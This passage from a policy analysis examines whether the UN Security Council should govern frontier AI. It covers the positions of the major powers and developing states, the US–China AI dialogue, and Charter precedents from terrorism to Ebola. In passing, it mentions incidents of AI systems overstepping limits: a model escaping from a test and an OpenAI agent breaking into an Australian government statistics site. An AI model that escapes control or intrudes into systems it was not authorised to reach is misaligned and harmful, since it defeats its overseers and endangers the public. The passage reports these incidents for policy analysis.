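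Washington's alternative to regulation is mostly voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six days after the Council meeting, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). An honest auditor could learn things that governments do not now know. But the accord has no legal force, and no Chinese developer signed it.

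The American position also has a commercial side. In February 2026, at a session on American AI exports, Kratsios said that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology available, without first trying to become self-sufficient (The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*). A country that takes this advice will often buy American models and then depend on safeguards that American companies choose.

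The United States took a different position less than two years earlier, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the Council's December 2024 meeting on AI. According to the automated summary in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), the United States favoured building a global consensus and pointed to the international network of AI safety institutes that it had launched. Britain's deputy ambassador thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The summary does not include an American request for binding Council rules, so the change since then has little to do with the Council's powers. The Biden administration wanted to lead the writing of international norms for AI, an effort the Trump administration regards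 as a threat.

### Russia

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council in September 2026 that reducing AI's risks depended above all on keeping humans in control of what it does. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he said that states should decide on those controls nationally and that any dialogue should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. An intergovernmental dialogue would presumably give company executives a much smaller part than they had that day, when three of the four invited speakers ran AI companies. Consensus would let any participating government block an agreement.

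Russia has also questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all. In December 2024 it opposed treating AI as a separate subject there and accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI governance, according to Digital Watch. The headline of the UN's own coverage, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, highlighted Russia's warning against "West-led rules". By 2026 the United States had given up writing such rules and agreed with Russia on one point, that each state should decide on its own controls.

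Russia's more specific worry is that the Council will pre-empt specialised forums. Security Council Report names two, the expert group on autonomous weapons and a UN working group on the security of information and communications technologies. Both were open to many more states than the Council is. If the Council's fifteen members adopted a text on a question that a larger group had spent years negotiating, the permanent members would have what they wanted and little reason to keep compromising with other states. A small state could share this worry even if it distrusts Russia.

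The objection is much stronger for military AI than for frontier AI. The expert group deals with weapons, and the working group dealt mainly with how states behave in computer networks. Neither group's mandate covered what a company must do when its model escapes from a test. On loss of control, there was very little for the Council to pre-empt apart from the General Assembly's new scientific panel and yearly dialogue, which produce reports and discussion but not rules.

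Russia has self-interested as well as principled reasons to oppose global rules made by the Council. Its veto means the Council cannot bind it against its will, but using the veto means voting alone, or nearly alone, in public. In a forum that works by consensus, a government can hold up a text with less attention. Russian companies are also well behind the leading AI developers, and a limit on building more capable models could keep them there.

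### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spent much of his statement of 23 September 2026 on access to AI. He criticised forming exclusive "small circles" in technology and forcing countries to choose sides, which he said served a few major powers' pursuit of digital hegemony, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). He said every state had the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). He linked access to security, arguing that rival blocs would produce incompatible systems and so endanger everyone. He also told technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

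Chinese officials repeatedly say that the world should weigh development and security equally. This appeals to countries with no frontier developer, which may worry less about losing control of a model than about never being allowed to use one. If the Council declared some models too dangerous to spread, the states that already had them would keep them, and everyone else would go without. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and China probably expects security rules to work the same way. In the Council's November debate, Fu warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and against building technological barriers, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad (2026).

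China does not oppose regulation itself. It already has domestic rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to The Indian Express. At the Council, Fu called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cooperation across borders.

Fu left open which body should act. In the published reports of his September speech, he does not ask the Council to adopt anything. A week earlier, the foreign ministry had called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI, a phrase that could cover the Council, the General Assembly or both (Global Times, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). When Chinese officials are more specific, they usually refer to the Assembly's work. In May, Fu urged states to advance the scientific panel and the global dialogue (ECNS, *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven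 digital dividends*, 2026). In July, at the dialogue's first full meeting, China's ambassador in Geneva argued that countries should work through the UN and that nobody should coerce them into taking sides (Zhang, 2026, in *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*).

China also wants a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Fu told UN members that President Xi Jinping had set out this plan and also expressed support for the UN process, according to the Bulgarian site Pogled.info (2026). China would presumably have more influence in an organisation it founded than in the Council, where four other states have vetoes.

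In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu stressed the Council's own role in "advancing global AI governance", according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI lethal autonomous weapons*, which relied on a report by the Turkish agency Anadolu. This is the one piece of evidence that China might want to move AI governance to the Council, but it is weak, and Ma was speaking mainly about human control and autonomous weapons. On balance, China wants UN bodies in which every state takes part to lead on AI, alongside China's own organisation, and it uses the Council mostly to say so. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) accurately describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN, but that is far from support for binding Council rules.

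China's developers also have not shown the Council how much oversight they would accept. Global Times, citing Reuters, reported before the September meeting that representatives of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were expected to brief it. Xinhua's report lists four invited speakers, none from either company.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

While their diplomats disagreed in New York, the two governments were setting up a direct channel. In September they held a first exchange on AI during trade consultations. Chinese state media called the exchange candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue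 and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

The American and Chinese versions of the September agreement match closely except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two sides differed more when they described the purpose of the talks. Bessent set out American aims in a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The fullest Chinese agenda is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which cites people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations and was published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the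 state broadcaster.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November; a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Aims for the November exchange | Share best practices for testing advanced models before release; keep human judgment in command | Agree how to grade risks; settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what consequences for failing to; let more countries be heard |
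| Leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions | Both countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

The US and Chinese accounts of the meeting in the table's last row differ. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not authorise major military operations by itself. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limit on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article says that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. If Bessent is right, the new understanding is broader than the 2024 one, but neither government has said how it would check the other's compliance.

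It is also unclear how the incident channel will work, and those details would decide whether either government ever uses it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash.

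United Daily News reported that the second exchange would take place on 27 November, under the same arrangements as the trade talks. Writing in Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) said it was still due that month and argued that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Whether the exchange took place remains unconfirmed. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the promise of talks by the end of November was at least partly kept, but their discussion was not the working session that officials had been preparing.

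### What the two gain, and what it means for everyone else

The most obvious gain is that Washington and Beijing are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, gives the example of AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is currently unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion. Doing so through a Council debate would be slow and very public.

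Two governments can also share information that they would not give all fifteen Council members, such as an honest incident report that may reveal what a model can do or how somebody broke into a secure network. Because the dialogue grew out of trade talks, each side can bargain over AI together with tariffs and chip licences, which it could not do in a UN working group. Neither side has to accept outside inspectors or a general rule that might bind it later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks. Chan still thought an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

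Other countries benefit if the channel prevents a crisis, since a conflict between the United States and China would hurt almost everyone. They would also be safer if the exchange on testing led both governments to demand more of their developers. But they are not part of the dialogue, and the published terms do not oblige either government to warn anybody else. After the Australian breach, for example, a US warning to China would not have helped Australia.

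Third states also have no say over which incidents count as serious. Washington and Beijing might reasonably agree to ignore incidents that threaten neither of them, which could include a breach of a small country's hospital records. If the two largest AI powers settle the definition between themselves, other governments would find it hard to reopen later, even in a forum where everyone has a vote.

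The US–China channel could still lead to a wider arrangement. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as developing at three scales, through coalitions of like-minded states, the US–China deal and the UN's universal processes, and suggests that these efforts might eventually come together at the UN. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda includes hearing from more countries, but Bessent's published remarks do not mention this. Given what Kratsios told the Council, the American government would probably resist turning a private arrangement into a UN one.

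### Self-interest and principle

A simple explanation for this opposition is that binding rules would be costly for the states that host frontier AI companies. This explanation fits the United States best. If the Council required licences for frontier models or slowed their development, American companies and investors would bear most of the cost, and Trump has said he wants the United States to stay ahead.

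This explanation fits the other permanent members less well. Russia objects to Council rules even though it has no frontier developer to protect. China has several, yet says it wants more international governance. France and Britain both host AI developers, and both asked the Council in September to support stronger oversight. France had been pressing the Council on the subject before the summer's incidents made it urgent. On 31 December 2025, France joined Denmark, Greece and Slovenia in a statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

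Still, France and Britain have less to lose from global rules than the United States, because their stake in frontier AI is much smaller. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors", according to Global Times, and Britain wants governments to see what developers are doing. Most of the models they want to inspect are American, so international rules could give both governments access that they would struggle to get alone. Macron also acknowledged that a race to build frontier models was under way and said that France meant to take part, so its support for oversight does not come from a wish to stay out of the industry.

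The American change of course is the best evidence against the simple explanation that states oppose global rules to protect their AI companies. The leading developers were already American in December 2024, and stronger rules would have cost them money then too. The government's view of international institutions changed with the president, and another election could change it again. Russia was as suspicious of rules written by others in 2026 as in 2024, and it may be harder to persuade even though it has less of an industry to defend.

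## The case for rules that every state helps to make

Most UN members have neither a frontier AI developer nor a veto. Unlike the US government, many of their governments want international rules for AI, but they do not want the countries that build the technology to write those rules for them.

In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's general debate, the yearly session at which leaders set out their concerns, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, only five delegations had mentioned it. The count shows how far the subject has spread but very little about agreement, since a mention can be a single sentence. Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister who chaired the debate, said that many speakers had asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who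 is accountable for the harm, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*.

### The argument from legitimacy

A country that trains no frontier models can still be harmed by one, as Australia was when an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare statistics site. Australia had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent. On most ideas of fairness, people exposed to a danger should have some influence over how others control it, especially if they did nothing to create it. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the General Assembly that AI would affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects her remarks with those of ten other governments.

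The veto makes the complaint stronger, because the United States and China could block any rules they disliked for their own companies. The rules that passed would probably be strict on countries without leading developers and lenient on those that have them. For example, the permanent members might accept a duty on every state to keep dangerous models away from terrorists but refuse inspections of the laboratories that build those models, even though both rules could be sensible.

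The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a similar case. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Council. Pakistan, India and Israel could choose not to join the treaty, but they could not opt out of a Council decision.

Some states also resent the Council for reasons that have little to do with AI. In May 2026 the Council held a debate on the UN Charter, summarised in the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*. The Czech foreign minister, Petr Macinka, said that small states often see the consequences of major decisions earlier than the great powers do. Pakistan's delegate said that when powerful states act outside the law, smaller ones wonder whether the Charter protects all nations equally. Somalia asked for two permanent African seats because Africa has more than a quarter of the UN's members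 and no permanent seat. A government that already doubts the Council's right to decide questions of war will not readily accept it as a regulator of technology.

### What governments asked for

Mottley's demand for a say in the rules was the most common. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake in shaping the rules" for developing and using AI. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), told the Security Council on 23 September that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, according to Global Times.

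It is less clear how much influence would satisfy these states. Mottley asked for an "opportunity to shape" the rules, and an open negotiation would give Barbados that even if none of its proposals made it into the final text. A vote would give it more influence, and a right to refuse the result would give it still more. The speakers mostly do not distinguish between these demands, which would require very different concessions from the United States and China.

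President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said that a common legal framework was long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. A convention fits the legitimacy argument well, because every state could help negotiate it and then decide whether to join. But Jahangir and Hendrix's summary of his speech doesn't describe what the convention would require, so it might deal with privacy or jobs rather than frontier models.

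Other leaders were more worried about being left without the technology. The DRC's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". She supported the UN's yearly dialogue on AI and a proposed fund to help countries build their own capacity. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh issued almost the same warning and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, offered to set up a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits.

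How much these countries stand to gain is uncertain. The Straits Times cites a World Bank estimate that AI could give developing countries a century of development in a decade if they quickly fixed their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The same article gives an International Monetary Fund estimate for sub-Saharan Africa of about 4% more output over ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year. If the most advanced models were delayed by a year or two, Africa would lose little if the Fund is closer to the truth, but could lose a great deal if the World Bank is. In the second case, African governments would be right to ask who had agreed to the delay.

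South Africa and the DRC both linked AI to their minerals, and South Africa wants more of them processed in Africa. The DRC mines most of the world's cobalt, which gives it some bargaining power, but cobalt's link to AI is weak because most of it goes into batteries, not the chips that train AI models.

Pakistan's position was between those who want to slow AI down and those who want more of it. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Council on 23 September that Pakistan took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access. This worry is reasonable, because if every developer stopped at its present level, the leaders would keep their lead, and a rule against building anything more capable would most restrict countries that had not started. A slowdown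 that applied to the leaders first, with wide access to models that had already passed safety tests, might meet Dar's objection.

Access and safety still conflict in some cases. A poor country might benefit most from a powerful model that anyone can download and run for free, but a terrorist group would also prefer such a model. Negotiators would have to choose, and the September speeches give little indication of what most governments would decide.

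### Governments that fear control more than AI

Nigeria, India and Argentina also lack a veto, but they spoke against caution or central control. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He was objecting more to fear of AI than to any particular rule. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to what it could do for health care, schools and farms.

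India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities. His position allows for shared principles but not for a regulator that could tell an Indian company what to build. President Javier Milei of Argentina opposed regulation by anyone. He said that government control over innovation gave some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and promised tax incentives, limited liability for companies operating AI agents, and no pre-emptive rules. Limited liability could affect other countries. For example, if an agent run from Argentina broke into a hospital network in Chile, the hospital might recover less from the company responsible.

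So a text that every state helped to make would also have to suit Argentina, or at least be adopted despite its opposition. The states without a veto agree that the strongest powers should not dictate terms to them, but disagree on whether the rules should be strict. Negotiators on frontier AI would face that question from the start.

### Where the ten elected members stand

The Council's ten elected members are the best placed of these states to act. Press accounts of the 23 September meeting focus on the company executives and the permanent members, and report positions from only two of the ten, Pakistan and the DRC. The table also lists what elected members said or did on other occasions.

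| Elected member | What it said or did | Where it would take the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Supported pacing without gatekeeping; in November, asked for forums "with universal participation" | UN bodies open to every state |
| DRC | Asked for a part in setting standards; supported the UN's yearly dialogue | Probably the General Assembly's bodies |
| Greece | Asked for an international regulator, and for the Council to examine the risks | A new regulator, with discussion in the Council |
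| Denmark | Joined a statement in December 2025 on keeping AI under the Council's attention | Discussion in the Council; took no side on who should make rules |
| Latvia | Held the November 2026 debate on technology and conflict | Discussion in the Council; no stated preference on rules |
| Bahrain, Colombia, Liberia, Panama, Somalia | No clear position in press accounts | Unknown |

Pakistan's preference is the clearest. It argued for discussing the danger in the Council and writing the rules elsewhere. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) opens by reporting that Pakistan urged the Council to establish strict guardrails. But it then reports that Ambassador Syed Haider Shah, who wanted restraint in military AI and human control of nuclear weapons, said that states should take up the development and use of these technologies in inclusive forums under the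 UN.

Greece came closest to supporting a Council role. In 2025 its prime minister asked the Council to govern AI. A year later its foreign minister, Giorgos Gerapetritis, rejected industry self-regulation and called for a strong international regulator with licences, supervision and penalties, according to the Greek news site Dnews. He also said the Council should look at both the risks of new technologies and their use in preventing conflict. He was speaking at an event, mainly about security at sea, that Greece and India organised alongside the General Assembly and that he co-chaired with Jaishankar. Greece could evidently work with India on AI even though the two governments want quite different amounts of control.

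In these accounts, none of the ten elected members asks for a binding Council decision on frontier AI, and France and Britain would need elected members' votes to pass any text. Even a sympathetic elected member would have to explain to its regional group why fifteen states should decide for everyone. Three of the five elected members with a visible position (Pakistan, Greece and Denmark) leave the Council at the end of 2026.

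### What elected members can do from inside

The monthly presidency is elected members' most reliable source of influence, as South Korea and Latvia found. If the alphabetical order holds, they will have it for seven months of 2027: Portugal in January, Trinidad and Tobago in March, Zimbabwe in June, Austria in July, Bahrain in August, Colombia in October and the DRC in November. The DRC could use its month to raise Wagner's complaint about standards with all fifteen members and invite states outside the Council to speak. Planning such a discussion does not guarantee that it will happen. Gerapetritis made his remarks about new technologies with Greece's October 2026 presidency in mind, but the main AI events that autumn took place during the French and Latvian presidencies.

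Informal meetings are easier still to hold, because they don't need the permanent members' agreement. They also let diplomats find out who might later support a text. Besides meetings on AI, the Stimson Center lists informal Arria-formula meetings on commercial spyware and on ransomware attacks against hospitals.

Elected members can also publish joint statements with any willing state. On 31 December 2025, its last day on the Council, Slovenia issued one with France, Denmark and Greece. The four recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security, promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for it, and said that the use of AI had to comply with international law. The statement took no position on who should govern AI, and the Stimson Center attributes this caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should play any part. A joint statement doesn't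 need the unanimity that a presidential statement requires, but it commits only the governments that sign it.

Writing a resolution is harder because, by custom, one member, known as the penholder, drafts the Council's texts on each subject. Britain, France and the United States are the penholders for most country files. Other members often see a draft only after those three have discussed it, when there is little time to change it. AI has no settled penholder because the Council has no AI file, so an elected member that offered the first draft could have more influence than it would on an older subject.

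Elected members have had some success in leading or sharing the drafting of resolutions. In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, which Ireland, then an elected member, wrote with the United States to exempt humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. In March 2024 all ten elected members drafted Resolution 2728, which demanded a ceasefire in Gaza. It passed with fourteen votes while the United States abstained. When the ten elected members proposed another ceasefire text in June 2025, it again received fourteen votes, but the United States vetoed it. Elected members who draft together can therefore win every other vote and still fail to win over the government whose agreement matters most, which on frontier AI would probably again be the United States.

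Any seven of the ten elected members can also defeat a text by abstaining together, even if all five permanent members support it. This would be most useful if the United States and China brought the Council an agreement they had already made, for example on which AI incidents count as serious. Seven elected members could demand changes before they let it pass. They would need to agree on the changes first, which could take some time because Greece wants a regulator and Pakistan is wary of gatekeeping.

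Short terms and small staffs weaken all of these tools. A permanent member's diplomats can spend years on one subject and call on specialists at home, and Britain and the United States have government institutes that test frontier models. A small mission may have one diplomat covering AI and several other issues. That diplomat has little means of checking an American or British claim about what a model can do. Independent scientists could help, and the UN's scientific panel is an obvious place to look for them.

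### The dispute over committee chairs

Elected members can do little when permanent members will not agree, as an unusual protest showed in August 2026. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown, appeared outside the Council chamber with the other nine elected members and the five states due to join in 2027, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Eight months into the year, the Council had still not chosen chairs and vice-chairs for its subsidiary bodies. Brown called it the longest such delay in the Council's history. He said that elected members had offered balanced proposals and that others were still blocking agreement.

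Subsidiary bodies include the committees that oversee sanctions. Elected members usually chair these committees. A chair sets the timetable, runs meetings and reports to the Council, which gives a small state a regular role beyond its month as Council president. If Council members don't agree on chairs, elected members lose much of that role and the committees' work suffers.

Brown did not name the permanent members, but ABC Color notes that only their ambassadors took no part. The newspaper does not report which of them objected or why, and Brown gave only one side of the argument. Still, it is hard to see who else could have been responsible when all ten elected members were standing together.

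The protest is good evidence that elected members can unite across regions and political differences when their own position is at stake. They timed it well, announcing it minutes before a debate on the Council's working methods that Denmark had organised as president for August. But they had been united for months without securing an agreement. If the Council created a committee on AI, members would have to agree on its chair too, so a permanent member that disliked the committee could delay it without casting a veto.

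### Would universal rules work better?

The usual objection to the legitimacy argument is that bodies open to every state are too slow, and the record on autonomous weapons supports it. Government experts began discussing these weapons in 2014. In November 2026, five weeks before his own deadline for a treaty, Guterres was still asking governments to start negotiating one, according to Geo News. Frontier models change several times a year, so a treaty on that timetable could be obsolete before it took effect.

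Part of that delay comes from the expert group's consensus rule, which lets any military power hold up a text. Universal bodies that vote can move faster. The Council has not moved quickly on AI either.

The second, more damaging reply is that rules written by every state would still need the consent of the states that host the developers, and American officials object to global rules whoever makes them. Kratsios told the Council that "this body and others like it" should not set up a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express.

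A treaty requires more from the United States than a Council resolution does. The United States ordinarily joins a treaty only if the president wants to and two-thirds of the Senate approves. The president can let a binding Council resolution pass just by telling the US ambassador to abstain. Anyone who mainly wants to bind the United States therefore has a reason to prefer the Council, even if an abstention is unlikely.

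Giving states equal votes is also imperfectly fair. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and India more than 1.4 billion, yet each has one vote in the General Assembly. Some of the governments that ask for a say at the UN allow their own citizens very little. These criticisms of the Assembly are fair, but they all apply to the Council too, where five members also have a veto.

The legitimacy argument is strongest on misuse. A rule against helping people build biological weapons works only if officials in nearly every country enforce it, and they are more likely to make the effort if their government helped to write the rule and can afford to apply it. Requests for money and training therefore serve safety too. Barbados's participation would do little about loss of control, because the remedy lies mostly with American and Chinese developers. But Barbados could reasonably insist on helping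 to decide when the United States and China must warn other countries and who pays for any damage.

Elected members could bring some of this into the Council without waiting for a treaty. Seven of them could refuse to vote for any binding text on AI until states outside the Council had seen the draft and commented on it in an open debate. This would take weeks rather than years. The veto would remain, but governments such as Barbados's could object before a rule bound them.

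## Whether frontier AI risk falls within the Council's powers

France, the United States and Barbados disagree about what the Council should do, but it can do only what the Charter empowers it to do. The Charter gives it compulsory powers over threats to the peace, and its drafters in 1945 were thinking mainly of armies. Some AI risks easily count as such threats, above all the risk that somebody uses a model to make a biological weapon. The incidents that led to the September 2026 meeting are much harder to classify that way.

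### What an Article 39 determination opens

The Charter does not define the three situations in Article 39: a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace and an act of aggression. Once the Council determines that one of them exists, it can impose sanctions under Article 41 and, if it thinks those are not enough, take military action under Article 42. It can also call for provisional measures under Article 40 to keep a crisis from getting worse while the facts are unclear. For example, it might ask a government to suspend a company's tests.

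A determination that frontier AI threatens the peace does not oblige anyone to act, because the Council must decide on any measures separately. Governments still have reason to resist a determination, because it allows the Council to adopt enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, and a government could argue that this covers the regulation of its own companies, but the bar does not apply to those measures. The United States or China could still veto them, but a host state without a permanent seat could not.

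The best judicial guide to the Council's discretion is a 1995 decision by the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council had created by resolution two years earlier. Duško Tadić, the first person the tribunal tried, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The judges rejected his appeal and held that the Council has "a very wide discretion" under Article 39, and that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than an act of aggression is. But they added that the Council is still bound by law, and that any finding of a threat must stay within the purposes and principles of the UN.

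The judges also read Article 41 broadly. They treated the sanctions it lists as examples, so the Council can choose any other measure short of armed force, including creating a new institution the Charter does not mention. They described these powers as coercive towards a "culprit State or entity", which suggests that the Council can target companies as well as governments.

The decision is weaker authority for AI than it first appears, because the judges were ruling on whether their own court should exist. They declined to say exactly where the limits of a "threat to the peace" lay, since Yugoslavia had been at war and Tadić no longer denied that there was a threat. Their remarks therefore give only general guidance on a danger that arises in peacetime. The Charter's drafters do seem to have wanted to give the Council "wide freedom of judgment" about when to intervene, according to drafting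 records quoted in a document in the Legal Tools database.

No court hears general appeals against the Council's decisions. The Yugoslavia tribunal reviewed the Council's decision to create it only because it had to determine whether it could try Duško Tadić. In most cases, then, the Council can declare something a threat to the peace if nine members vote to do so and no permanent member vetoes it.

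### Dangers without an armed attack

The Council has often applied its powers to dangers other than invasion. The table shows how it described three of them and how a draft resolution described a fourth.

| Danger | Description | Vote | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (Resolution 1368, 2001) | "a threat to international peace and security" | Unanimous | Cooperation to bring the attackers to justice |
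| Ebola (Resolution 2177, 2014) | "a threat to international peace and security" | Unanimous | Medical aid, open borders, better public information |
| COVID-19 (Resolution 2532, 2020) | "likely to endanger the maintenance of international peace and security" | Unanimous | A ceasefire and a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days |
| Climate change (draft, 2021) | "a key risk to global peace, security and stability" | 12 for, 2 against, 1 abstention; vetoed by Russia | Attention to climate risks in UN conflict prevention |

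None of these descriptions uses the exact words of Article 39. Pobjie (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, argues that a "threat to the peace" is a narrower category than a "threat to international peace and security", and probably requires a danger that is both more likely and more serious. The Council has not used the two phrases consistently, since it used the broader one for Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994 and still took measures under Chapter VII. If the Council described frontier AI as a threat to international peace and security in a resolution, it would therefore be unclear whether it meant to use its compulsory powers.

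**Terrorism.** The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council declared that any act of international terrorism was a threat. Because the declaration covered terrorism in general, it supported the general duties that the Council imposed on every state later that month in Resolution 1373. If terrorists used a frontier model to plan an attack, the Council could rely on this precedent without new doctrine for AI. The main objection has been that UN members have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, so a government can use the Council's rules against opponents who are not terrorists. A duty concerning "AI incidents" would have the same weakness until governments agreed on what an incident was.

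An earlier case is closer to loss of control over AI. In 1999 the Council unanimously determined in Resolution 1267 that the Taliban's failure to meet the Council's demands, which included no longer sheltering terrorists, was a threat to international peace and security. A government's failure to restrain a private group can thus count as such a threat. But the Taliban were protecting people who meant to kill, which a host state with lax rules for AI companies is not doing.

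Resolution 2177, adopted in 2014 in response to Ebola, was the first in which the Council called a health issue a threat to international peace and security, according to the Global Observatory. Cases were doubling every three weeks, and the outbreak was undermining the stability of countries that had recently been at war. The presidents of Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea had asked for help. The American delegate counted 130 co-sponsors, more than for any earlier resolution. Colombia, which was not on the Council, objected that the crisis was not strictly a security matter and that the General Assembly should decide who was competent to deal with it, according to the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014).

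The Council's 2014 Ebola resolution shows that it can find a threat to international peace and security even when no hostile actor is behind it. But the resolution only urged states to act and imposed no duties on them. It also relied on existing rules, the World Health Organization's temporary recommendations. The Council could support technical standards for AI in the same way, but no comparable body has yet written any that most governments accept. And in 2014 the countries where the danger arose wanted the Council's help, whereas the United States has told the Council to stay out of regulating AI.

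The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and the Council adopted its resolution on the disease sixteen weeks later, on 1 July. Pobjie blames the delay on disagreements among the permanent members, chiefly China and the United States. Those two governments argued largely over whether the text should mention the World Health Organization. The delay suggests that another dispute between them could remove the speed that supporters of Council action on AI stress as an advantage.

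Resolution 2532, on COVID-19, uses wording from Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes. ESIL Reflections' *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19* treats the resolution as a recommendation, even though the Council "demands" a ceasefire in it. Pobjie argues that the Council can also make binding decisions outside Chapter VII, using its general responsibility for peace under Article 24, and the International Court of Justice's Namibia opinion supports her. If she is right, the Council could impose a reporting duty for AI incidents without first finding a threat to the peace under Article 39. This route would be more cautious than Chapter VII but less certain, because a government that disliked the duty would probably deny that it was binding.

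The resolution's operative demands concerned wars, and it did not tell governments how to control the virus. The Council could treat AI the same way, by addressing its effects on existing conflicts and making no demands of developers.

**Climate change.** Ireland and Niger, both elected members at the time, proposed the 2021 draft resolution. It made a modest request, that the Secretary-General build climate-related security risks into the UN's strategies for preventing conflict. The draft had 113 co-sponsors, but Russia vetoed it, India voted against it and China abstained. According to VOA, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, opposed a "generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security. Russia feared that other members would use climate change as a pretext to put any country on the Council's agenda, according to Interfax (2021).

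India objected that the Council neither works by consensus nor reflects the interests of developing countries. China preferred to deal with climate risks country by country, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk*. The Planetary Security Initiative (2021) reports that the opponents wanted climate policy to stay with the UN climate convention. Niger's ambassador asked why the Council could adopt a resolution on COVID-19 but not on climate change.

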